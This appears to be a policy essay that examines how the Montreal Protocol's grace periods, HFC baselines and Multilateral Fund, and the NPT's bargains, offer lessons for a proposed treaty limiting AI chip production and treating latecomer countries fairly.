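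China ended ordinary CFC production in July 2007 and India in August 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. They did so with money from the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries had set up to pay for the phase-out. By 2011, according to UNEP, developing countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 87 per cent and had virtually eliminated CFCs.

CFC substitutes made this growth possible, though they were not ready when governments signed the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had dropped its research on most alternatives around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. In 1988 DuPont and other companies announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging. DeSombre writes that many later substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and that firms developed them because the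 treaty guaranteed a market. By 1999 an Indian refrigerator maker could buy a compressor and a gas that richer countries had already tested.

edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, a news report from the start of the 1999 freeze, explains that developing countries needed the delay to find money and introduce other technologies. Refrigerators can run on other gases, but people who want advanced AI chips have no comparable substitute, and Rapidus would want a delay in order to enter the business and stay in it. Article 5 shows that latecomers will accept a limit after a period of growth when they can do without the limited product. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on a product they still want.

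### Smuggling between the two schedules

From 1996 to 2010, CFCs could legally be made for some customers but not sold to others. Smugglers bought them cheaply in some places and sold them in others where they were scarce. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among smuggled goods. Industry estimated in the mid-1990s that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use were illegal. DeSombre, who reports both figures, adds that nobody knew the true size of the trade.

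Most of the demand came from car air conditioning. Converting an older car to a new gas cost between $200 and $800, while a garage could refill it with smuggled CFCs and make as much as $2,000 on a canister. A US federal tax on ozone-depleting chemicals widened the gap. It rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995, when it had roughly tripled the price of many of them.

Smuggling was easy as well as profitable. Traders could buy CFCs cheaply in Mexico or with low taxes in Canada and drive them across the border. Others declared that a cargo was passing through the United States, bound for a country where it was legal, and then never sent it on. New CFCs also look the same as recycled ones, which remained legal, so finding a canister did not prove a crime.

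The two schedules only partly caused the smuggling. They kept legal production going, and some Western companies set up joint ventures in developing countries to continue making the chemicals. But much of the illegal supply seems to have come from Russia, which counted as an industrial country and had failed to stop production on time. DeSombre considered demand in rich countries the most important cause, and she attributed that demand mainly to taxes and the cost of converting equipment. She expected the trade to shrink as old cars were scrapped. Large industrial users had mostly avoided smuggled CFCs because the gas was often impure and could damage expensive machinery.

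Different limits in different countries will create some trade of this kind whenever the product is easy to move and hard to trace. AI chips are small and valuable, so a treaty that let latecomers grow would need to track their chips after sale.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The more serious violation came after the grace period ended. By 2010 every country's limit for ordinary uses of CFCs was zero, and reported production was close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues announced that somebody was emitting large amounts of CFC-11.

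The team estimated emissions from the concentration of CFC-11 in the air. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas slowly and at a fairly well-known rate, so its concentration should fall predictably once emissions decline. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast as in the previous decade, and the team calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but leaks from a shrinking stock of old equipment should not increase.

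A global average cannot show where the gas comes from, so in 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used frequent measurements from two stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. Readings there jump when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather models to trace that air back along its path, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce all the readings. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. The increase was mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

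This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world, so the origin of the remainder is uncertain. Actual production must have exceeded the emissions, because foam traps much of the gas and releases it over decades. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials acknowledged some illegal production but disputed its scale. By 2019, after a crackdown, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level.

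An extra 7,000 tonnes is about an eighth of China's old baseline. It shows that people will break a ban even when a substitute exists, if the banned product is cheaper and a small plant can make it. China had no CFC allowance left by then, so this is not evidence that the ten-year delay failed, although two decades of legal growth had left more people in China who knew how to make the gas.

Governments have been slow to fill the gaps in monitoring that the episode exposed. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting, the parties could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade. They were also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for.

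### Two groups and a new formula for HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. They do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce them. Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, but not all, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Kigali Amendment therefore requires a phase-down of 80 or 85 per cent rather than a ban.

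The parties fought over which years to use for the baseline. Industrial countries pressed developing countries to accept 2020 to 2022, while India and others wanted 2024 to 2026, which would capture more growth. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, complained in *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) that rich countries were using early finance and exemptions for hot countries to isolate those who held out. The parties ended the dispute by accepting both periods and splitting the Article 5 parties into two groups.

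Group 1 contains most developing countries, including China and Brazil. Group 2 contains ten countries: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The official reason for Group 2's later dates is that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places, according to the Ozone Secretariat's draft of the same briefing.

| | Most industrial countries | Group 1 | Group 2 |
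|---|---|---|---|
| Years for average HFC output or use | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit (% of baseline) | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| First cut for developing countries | – | to 90% in 2029 | to 90% in 2032 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The second row involves hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an interim replacement for CFCs that destroys less ozone. Article 5 parties must end nearly all use of HCFCs by 2030. The HCFC baseline for these parties is their average for 2009 and 2010. Because many users would move from HCFCs to HFCs, negotiators added part of the HCFC baseline to the HFC baseline to give countries room to switch.

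A country that used HFCs equivalent to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2020 to 2022, and has an HCFC baseline equivalent to 80 million, would have an HFC baseline of 152 million tonnes (100 plus 65 per cent of 80). It could raise its HFC use by about half before reaching its first limit.

The formula can count the same equipment twice. If a factory switched from HCFCs to HFCs in 2015, its HFC use is included in the 2020 to 2022 average and its old HCFC use in the 65 per cent HCFC addition. International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) argues that this severely overestimates the baselines of the countries that gave up HCFCs fastest. The countries that most need the addition are those that have not yet switched.

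### How much room the formula gave

In 2024 China used HFCs equivalent to 572 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a baseline of 905 million, and produced the equivalent of 1.26 billion tonnes, against a baseline of 1.85 billion. It could have raised use by 58 per cent and production by 47 per cent without breaking its limits. Both figures are also below the limit of 70 per cent of baseline that applies from 2035 to 2039, so if China held use and production at 2024 levels, it would not have to cut either until 2040.

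Chinese officials present this as a success. According to Xinhua's *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标* (2026), China has "overfulfilled" its target, with cumulative production 1.185 billion tonnes below its commitments and use 759 million tonnes below. Much of that gap comes from the size of the baseline, since a country can stay under a limit set far above its output without doing anything. China has also restricted production through national quotas.

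For all Article 5 parties together, HFC use in 2024 was 20 per cent below the combined baseline. The real gap is wider, because the use total includes Group 2 countries such as Bahrain that have no baseline yet. The gap also varied widely between countries. Brazil was 40 per cent below its limit and Côte d'Ivoire 87 per cent below, while Angola reported use of 3,877,981 tonnes against a limit of 3,878,000.

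Some small countries have already exceeded their limits. Mali reported nearly four times its limit for 2025, and Cabo Verde almost three times its limit for 2024. Mongolia and Samoa were also over their limits for 2025. These may be reporting errors, as several earlier cases were. If the figures are right, though, they show a weakness in any baseline drawn from past use, even if the baseline years are late. A country whose growth starts after those years is in much the same position as one under a plain freeze.

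The Secretariat's October 2026 briefing describes good progress. By then, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In Article 5 parties, the fall began in 2023, a year before any of them faced a limit. The July draft calls this early decline a significant achievement.

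Part of the decline in Article 5 output since 2022 may be the end of an artificial peak rather than a real move to other gases. Output peaked in 2022, the last year that counted towards Group 1's baseline. Chinese trade press reported that HFC makers sold at or below cost from 2020 to 2022 to build up the output record on which they expected the government to base their quotas. If those reports are right, the artificial peak also raised the limits. The global totals don't show how much of the decline came from each cause.

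Group 2's baseline years run until the end of 2026, so those countries still have the same incentive. EIA (2026) points to the United Arab Emirates, which reported HFC use of 149 million tonnes in 2024, more than India and Brazil combined and second only to China among Article 5 parties. EIA does not establish why, and stockpiling or trade may have contributed. A single year at that level adds almost 50 million tonnes to a three-year average.

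Headroom also weakens the pressure to change. According to EIA, 82 per cent of the national HFC plans so far would let use keep growing until at least 2029, despite the freeze in 2024. New air conditioners bought in those years will need servicing for a decade or more.

### Why South Korea still has a developing country's schedule

South Korea qualified for Article 5 status in the 1990s and still has it, although it joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1996. In 2021 the United Nations' trade and development body moved it to the group of developed economies. South Korea does not draw on the Multilateral Fund, but it belongs to Group 1 for HFCs, so it may stay at 100 per cent of its baseline until 2029. Japan had to come down to 60 per cent of its baseline in 2024, and by then was using only 36 per cent.

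Article 5 has no provision that would move South Korea to the other schedule. Eligibility depends on a country's use of CFCs and halons before 1999, not on later changes in its income or industry. Singapore has kept its status for the same reason. Several of the countries with the longest delay, such as Qatar and Kuwait, are among the richest in the world per person. Heat at least meets Swanson's test for special treatment, because a country can't change its climate to qualify.

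China affects the total far more, because in 2024 it accounted for about 85 per cent of world HFC production, measured by warming effect. It is the incumbent by any ordinary definition, yet it still has a latecomer's schedule and baseline.

Keeping a country's status fixed helps companies deciding whether to build a plant, because they want to know which limit will apply in fifteen years. If status could change, a country close to the threshold might hide its growth to avoid crossing it. Fixed status mattered little for CFCs because every schedule ended at zero, so a rich country with the wrong status gained a few extra years at most. Under a permanent cap on chips, fixed status could leave a former latecomer with its growth allowance long after it had caught up.

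A few countries have given up Article 5 status voluntarily. Slovenia, Malta and Romania each asked to leave the list around the time they joined the European Union, whose rules on these chemicals were already stricter than the Article 5 schedule.

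## What did the Multilateral Fund pay for, and did the money matter?

India and China refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 despite the ten-year delay it offered. Most other developing countries held back too, and only 21 developing countries had ratified it by January 1991.

India and China argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay to stop it, while poorer countries had hunger and disease to deal with first. They had leverage because they already made CFCs and expected to sell many more refrigerators. Tieszen (2010), in *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, reports that India and China refused at the London meeting in June 1990 to follow the industrial countries without economic help. The United States had opposed a new fund until that month, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate aid. The meeting created the Multilateral Fund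 to pay developing countries' costs of giving up the controlled chemicals.

India and China made ratification conditional on raising the Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget from $160 million to $240 million. The Fund's website still lists the lower figure, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives the higher one. Early estimates put China's needs at $1.4 billion and India's at $1.964 billion. Even $240 million was only about 7 per cent of that total, and the two countries had to share it with every other recipient. So when China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, they did so largely on the expectation that donors would keep refilling the Fund.

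Donors refilled the Fund every three years. By the end of 2025 it had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries. Many of the projects were small. The Fund pays for at least one full-time ozone official in even the smallest recipient country, and for training customs officers and refrigerator mechanics.

### What counted as an extra cost

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which the treaty's members set out in a list. They include converting a factory, buying patents and designs, training staff and scrapping equipment before it wears out. The Fund deducts whatever the firm would have spent anyway and whatever the firm gains from the change.

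Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and uses 60 tonnes of CFCs, most of it to blow the foam in the walls and the rest in the cooling circuits. Investors from a rich country own a fifth of the company. The figures in this example are invented, but the deductions follow the Fund's rules in the 1990s.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foam machines and fire protection for a flammable substitute | $600,000 |
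| Equipment to fill cooling circuits with a new gas | $200,000 |
| Trials and training | $50,000 |
| Less the part of the foam machines' price that buys extra speed | –$100,000 |
| Six months of higher running costs, at $2 a refrigerator | $100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $850,000 |
| Less the foreign owners' fifth | –$170,000 |
| Grant | $680,000 |

The grant comes to $11.33 for each kilogram of CFCs that the factory gives up. In 1995 the Fund set a ceiling of $13.76 a kilogram for household refrigerators, so this project would meet that limit. The company would still have to pay the $170,000 and buy the faster machines. After six months it would also bear the higher running costs, which are $200,000 a year unless the new parts get cheaper.

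Applicants had a reason to inflate their claims. By the end of 2004 they had asked for $3.21 billion and received $1.97 billion, because the Fund's reviewers found that much of the rest was not an incremental cost or fell outside the guidelines.

The rule also favours countries that already have industry to convert. China had received $851 million by July 2009, about a third of all the money. Tieszen notes that because the Fund put efficiency ahead of equity, China benefited from being the developing world's largest user of these chemicals. A poor country with no CFC industry could get help with repair workshops and paperwork, but no money for factories.

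### Equal votes and a conditional duty

Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the Executive Committee, which approves the projects. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other. The committee never held a vote in the Fund's first 14 years. At the World Bank, a country's votes depend largely on its shareholding.

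Donors' shares follow the United Nations budget scale, which is based mainly on national income, and no donor pays more than 22 per cent. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), written for the London talks, had offered the alternative of charging each country according to its use of the chemicals in 1986. By choosing the UN scale, governments based contributions on donors' ability to pay rather than on the harm each had done.

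The London meeting also added three paragraphs to Article 5 that linked developing countries' duties to the money. Under paragraph 5, their capacity to meet the limits, and their success in doing so, "will depend upon" effective delivery of finance and technology. An earlier UNEP draft would have made the obligation itself "subject to" finance and technology. Under the adopted version, a country that gets too little help must still meet the limits, but it has a strong argument for leniency if it fails.

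Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps but still can't comply because finance or technology has fallen short may notify the treaty's secretariat in writing. The parties must then consider the case at their next annual meeting and decide what to do. Under paragraph 7, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country between the notification and that meeting, or for longer if the parties agree.

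So a notification normally gives a country a reprieve of a year or less, and it doesn't oblige donors to pay anything. It seems no government has ever sent one. The clause may have mattered more as a threat, since a notification from China would have embarrassed the donors and put the whole phase-out in doubt.

The Fund could also withhold money from countries that broke the rules. From 2000 it concentrated on national phase-out plans, which set a reduction for each year, and it released the next payment only after an independent check. By June 2005 it had signed 71 such agreements with 47 countries.

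### Paying chemical plants to close

The owner of a CFC plant loses the business when it closes, unlike the owner of a refrigerator factory that converts, so the Fund compensated CFC producers for lost profits as well as for equipment. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production by 2010. Later agreements added smaller sums to bring both countries' deadlines forward.

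China's production baseline was about 47,000 tonnes a year and India's about 22,600, so the 1999 payments came to around $3,200 per tonne of annual output in China and $3,600 in India. Tieszen gives much larger figures for production approved for phase-out, 142,565 tonnes for China and 31,004 for India, but these also cover halons and other chemicals.

Part of the money paid for earlier cuts than the treaty required. The Protocol let India keep making its full baseline amount until the end of 2004. Under the closure agreement, India's limit fell to about 20,700 tonnes in 2000 and to 13,200 in 2004. Over those five years, the agreement removed about 28,000 tonnes that India could otherwise have made legally. The rest of the money paid for closures that the treaty already required, but that India might not have carried out without compensation.

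The World Bank managed both agreements and sent auditors to the plants each year. A plant needs somewhat more than a tonne of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, to make a tonne of CFCs, so auditors could compare a plant's purchases of the chemical with its reported output and check both against sales and stocks. When a plant closed, its owner had to dismantle the main equipment so that nobody could restart the plant.

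These checks worked for plants the auditors knew about but could not detect small, undeclared ones, which were probably the source of the illegal CFC-11 in eastern China after 2012.

### When new plants stopped qualifying

If a fund pays to convert or close factories, somebody may build one to collect the money. The Executive Committee set cut-off dates in response. A plant that opened after the relevant date could operate within its country's limit, but the Fund would not pay to convert it.

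| Chemicals | No funding for capacity installed after |
|---|---|
| CFCs and others in the first phase-outs | 25 July 1995 |
| HCFCs | 21 September 2007 |
| HFCs, Group 1 countries | 1 January 2020 |
| HFCs, Group 2 countries | 1 January 2024 |

The HCFC date is the day the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out of those chemicals, so nobody could react to the agreement by building an eligible plant. The parties gave much more warning of the HFC dates, which they set at the Kigali meeting more than three years ahead for most developing countries and more than seven for India and the Gulf states.

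Under the cut-offs, a plant could be allowed to produce without being entitled to compensation. A Chinese HFC line that opened in 2021 would have added to China's baseline, which covers 2020 to 2022, but it would not have qualified for a grant, so its owner might have to pay to convert it later. Governments could treat chip plants the same way, letting a late plant run without promising to compensate its owner if limits tightened.

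### Did the money change what countries did?

Fund officials have estimated its effect by comparing developing countries' actual use of CFCs and halons with a simple projection. These countries used about 188,000 tonnes in 1986. At the growth rate of the time, roughly 9 per cent a year, they would have used 570,000 tonnes in 1999. They actually used about 212,000, and the officials concluded that the Fund had contributed significantly to avoiding the other 358,000.

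The comparison assumes that growth would have continued unchanged for 13 years, but substitutes became available and treaty members stopped trading CFCs with non-members. The 358,000 tonnes is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that restrained use after 1986, including the Fund.

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, examined the narrower question of why developing countries reported their data. He used official documents and interviews to follow the treaty's compliance committee from 1990 to 1995. The committee summoned 16 countries that had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, while half of those it questioned brought some figures or sent them shortly beforehand. Victor concluded that money from the Fund for collecting data had done even more than the questioning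 to improve reporting. The Fund also made its support conditional on reporting baseline figures. The only threat to cut a country off, made against Mauritania, produced results almost at once.

This is good evidence that money can improve reporting, but reporting costs little compared with closing a factory. Victor's study also ended more than three years before developing countries faced their first CFC limit, and one threat against a small country does not show how China would have responded.

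Tieszen cites Zhao and Ortolano (2003), who called the Fund China's "dominant incentive" to ratify but acknowledged others. China also wanted new technology, and it would have lost export markets for goods containing CFCs if it had not ratified. A government's motives are hard to rank afterwards, especially when it had been bargaining for money and had good reason to stress how much the money mattered.

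No evaluation has had a proper comparison group, because nearly every developing country joined the treaty and could draw on the Fund. Two rough comparisons are possible, and they suggest different answers about whether the money mattered.

Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not count as developing countries, so they had to meet the 1996 deadline without the Fund. They warned in 1995 that they would miss it. Victor judged that they could not comply without costly projects. Another body, the Global Environment Facility, agreed to finance these projects once the compliance committee had approved the countries' plans. This suggests that outside money mattered. But these countries also had much less time than India or China, and their economies had collapsed.

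South Korea had the later deadline given to developing countries, and it met its CFC limits without money from the Fund. It was rich enough to pay for its own conversion, and it exported cars and refrigerators to countries that would have restricted trade with it if it had stayed outside the treaty. For a country in that position, the threat to its exports may have been enough to secure compliance.

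#### The trade ban and the substitutes

Treaty members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. These measures and the Fund's first payments came in the same few years, when China and India were deciding whether to join, so the dates alone cannot show which had the greater effect.

But the trade ban and the Fund worked at different stages. The ban penalized countries for staying outside the treaty, and put much less pressure on them once they had joined. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the parties first suspended a member's trade rights in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading HCFCs with other members. The Fund kept paying countries for decades after they joined, and many of its payments depended on verified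 cuts.

The Fund's effect is therefore clearest in the closure agreements. In 2000, no trade rule required India to make fewer CFCs than its baseline, and the treaty did not require it until 2005. India accepted the lower limits in return for money, though demand for CFCs was also falling, so its plants might have cut some output anyway.

Substitutes made all of this much cheaper. When a new gas costs little more than a CFC, the incremental cost is mostly a one-time purchase of new machines, which a modest grant can cover. If every substitute had stayed far more expensive than CFCs, the Fund would have had to subsidise running costs every year or leave manufacturers to bear them. With no usable substitutes, it would have had to compensate people for going without refrigerators.

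The Fund's money, together with the trade ban, probably mattered a great deal in bringing China and India into the treaty. The money also improved reporting and led some plants to cut production early. There is much weaker evidence that developing countries would have kept using CFCs indefinitely without the Fund.

### What carbon credits did for HFC-23

Critics object that such payments can make harmful production more profitable, and a notorious example comes from the carbon market. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to help meet their emissions targets.

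Plants that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce a small amount of HCFC-22's waste gas, HFC-23. Carbon credit rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant might produce 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22, and burning it would earn 351 credits. At €10 a credit, the plant would receive about €3,500, more than the HCFC-22 was worth.

Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, while capturing and burning the gas would cost less than €100 million. Plant owners and the governments that taxed them kept most of the difference. China taxed the revenue at 65 per cent.

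The profits gave owners a reason to make more HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, or to run their plants in ways that produced more waste. The mechanism's officials had foreseen some of this, so they restricted credits to plants that were already operating in the early 2000s and capped the output and the share of waste that could earn them. Even so, Lambert Schneider examined the plants' monitoring data in 2011 and found two that had produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

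The windfall came from paying a market price for something that cost almost nothing to do. The Multilateral Fund pays what a project costs, regardless of the market value of its climate benefit, and now helps developing countries control HFC-23 on those terms. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that this work, together with preparing plans to reduce HFC production, would need only $11.76 million from 2027 to 2029. The Kigali Amendment also requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, so a factory owner can no longer present routine destruction as a voluntary act that deserves a large reward.

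That reply answers the HFC-23 case well, but it is less convincing for the closure payments, because a producer's lost profits count as part of the cost of closing. India's two newest CFC producers opened their plants after governments had agreed to cut CFC use, and both later benefited from a share of the $82 million. The 1995 cut-off date was too late to exclude them. The Fund's defenders can fairly say that these companies had a legal right to produce CFCs until 2010, and that buying them out early was better for the ozone layer.

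### A smaller budget in 2026

In 2023 governments set the Fund's budget at $965 million for the following three years, its largest so far. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Much of the money in both budgets was left over from earlier years.

| Millions of dollars | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
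| Carried over | 428.7 | 335 |
| Interest | 10.7 | – |
| Total | 965 | 695 |

New contributions fell by almost a third, to their lowest level since the Fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. In May, the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. It later lowered the range to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed budget is 57 per cent of the bottom of the revised range and 41 per cent of the top.

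Many delegates said that the $695 million replenishment did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Donors had already questioned the experts' estimate at talks in July. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Australia and the United States thought the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed, and that New Zealand complained that large sums rolled over whenever the experts overestimated. China, Indonesia and others wanted the budget to match the experts' figure.

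The donors had a point. The experts calculated the required cuts from each country's baseline, although developing countries' combined HFC use was already well below that level, and assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join by 2029. But they also left out the cost of project offices and took 15 per cent off manufacturing grants to allow for foreign ownership. Reversing those two choices could raise the total by about 15 per cent.

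Projects can be slow to start and the HFC programme is young, so unspent money does not prove a lack of need. The Ozone Secretariat reported that by October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total. Most of the large factory conversions are still to come, and the experts expect recipients to need another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion from 2030 to 2032.

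Recipients have accepted HFC limits that run into the 2040s, while donors commit money for only three years at a time. The Fund signs longer agreements with individual countries, but the later payments depend on budgets that governments have not yet settled. If the money falls short, a country can use Article 5 to get a hearing and temporary protection from non-compliance proceedings, but not to make donors pay.

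The closure agreements gave China and India better protection because the two countries received the money in yearly instalments as they reduced output. If donors had stopped paying at the end of 2004, India would still have had working plants and recent output of more than half its baseline, although the treaty's own limits would have continued to tighten.

A chipmaker that accepted payments to delay its plant would have fewer options if the payments stopped, because its engineers would have taken other jobs and its process would have fallen further behind each year. It would therefore need much more of the money at the start.

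## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty offer the states it held back?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's (NPT) ban on acquiring nuclear weapons applied to countries without them from the day they joined, with nothing like the ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol gave latecomers. Nearly all of these countries joined anyway, and the treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, now has 191 parties. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the NPT.

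### The 1967 line

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

The treaty contains no growth allowance for weapons, and adding one is not realistic. A country that had not exploded a device by the treaty's cutoff date can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. India first exploded one in 1974, so it would have to give up its arsenal to join. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. Moving the date would take an amendment approved by a majority of parties, including all five weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear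 plants.

The drafters set the cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status eighteen months before the signing, so no government could rush a test to qualify. The Kigali Amendment used future baseline years, so countries could raise their HFC production or consumption in those years to get a larger allowance.

Article IX(3) limits which states may have nuclear weapons but not how many they may have. China, which had conducted five tests, got the same legal status as the United States, which had about 30,000 warheads. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. The same kind of rule for AI chips would be harsher on latecomers than a freeze, because it would shut out Rapidus while letting TSMC build as many plants as it liked.

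### What the treaty offered instead

Non-weapon states promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. The weapon states accepted no such inspections under the treaty. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Parties able to help others must do so, with due consideration for developing areas. The article sets no sums or deadlines, and the treaty created no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund.

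Article IV also does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two technologies that matter most for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is under 1 per cent in natural uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs usually need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. In *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt reads the treaty as implicitly allowing states to build both kinds of plant under inspection, which would leave them close to a weapon if they wanted one. The United States has long denied that Article IV includes a right to enrich.

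Article V offered nuclear explosions for civil engineering, at a price that excluded the cost of developing the devices. Some engineers at the time hoped to dig canals this way, but the service never started.

Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It lists no measures and gives no timetable.

The treaty also provided for a review conference after five years, and for more at five-year intervals if a majority asked. According to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), British officials planned to tell West Germany that this would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. The Swedish negotiator Alva Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden proposed explicitly allowing states to leave the treaty if disarmament was slow, but the other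 negotiators refused, and states can do little at the conferences except complain. Negotiators who promised Japan a later review of a chip limit would face Myrdal's question too, unless they wrote in a consequence, such as releasing reserved output if the incumbents had not made agreed cuts.

The last concession was a limited term. West Germany's chancellor objected to binding a younger generation for ever, and Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset". The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty. Harries describes the fixed term as a pressure valve, because it made the non-weapon states' sacrifice look at least somewhat conditional. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that decision, reports that those who wanted to make the extension depend on progress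 towards disarmament were decisively defeated. The non-weapon states gave up their only scheduled chance to withhold consent, but they kept the right to withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests.

The most valuable offer to American allies was Washington's guarantee of nuclear protection, which was not part of the treaty. Japan and West Germany complained about their unequal status while pressing Washington to strengthen that guarantee. Countries outside the alliances got a Security Council resolution promising action against nuclear threats, but India did not trust it. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a guaranteed supply from the incumbents, and a government that doubted the guarantee would want its own chip plant.

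### A bargain, or a hierarchy with concessions added?

Diplomats usually describe the NPT as a grand bargain. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* sets out the terms: states without nuclear weapons renounce them, and in exchange the states that have them work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina at the time called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the same publication.

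The two superpowers already disagreed in 1968 about what the treaty was for. Hunt recounts that the American ambassador presented three purposes to the United Nations one day in April: stopping the spread of weapons, sharing peaceful technology and disarming. His Soviet counterpart then said, on the same day, that the treaty's main purpose was to close every route to the bomb.

Historians working from newly opened archives tend to be sceptical of the bargain. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews a 2014 collection of such work edited by Roland Popp and Andreas Wenger. One contributor, Dane Swango, argued that Article IV was hardly a concession, because the United States carried on with its existing aid policy and chose recipients to suit its own interests. Popp thought the treaty made only a limited difference at first. In his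 introduction, Gavin adds that the superpowers worked together because neither wanted other countries to have the bomb, and that they also relied on threats of sanctions and promises of protection.

Harries gives more weight to the concessions. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 contained nothing like Article VI. Other governments got it added, and without it the treaty might not have attracted enough signatures. He still thinks that most states accepted the inequality because they feared the spread of weapons more. Hunt's *Into the Bargain* (2013) calls the result a "fusion of a nuclear hierarchy and a grand bargain", and credits the non-nuclear states with writing some of their preferences into the text.

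These accounts differ less than they seem to. The hierarchy came first, and the concessions made the treaty easier to sign. Swango asks whether the stronger side would have done the same thing anyway, which is a useful test for any allowance. Much of Article IV seems to fail it. Article VI passes on its wording, though that wording doesn't commit anyone to very much.

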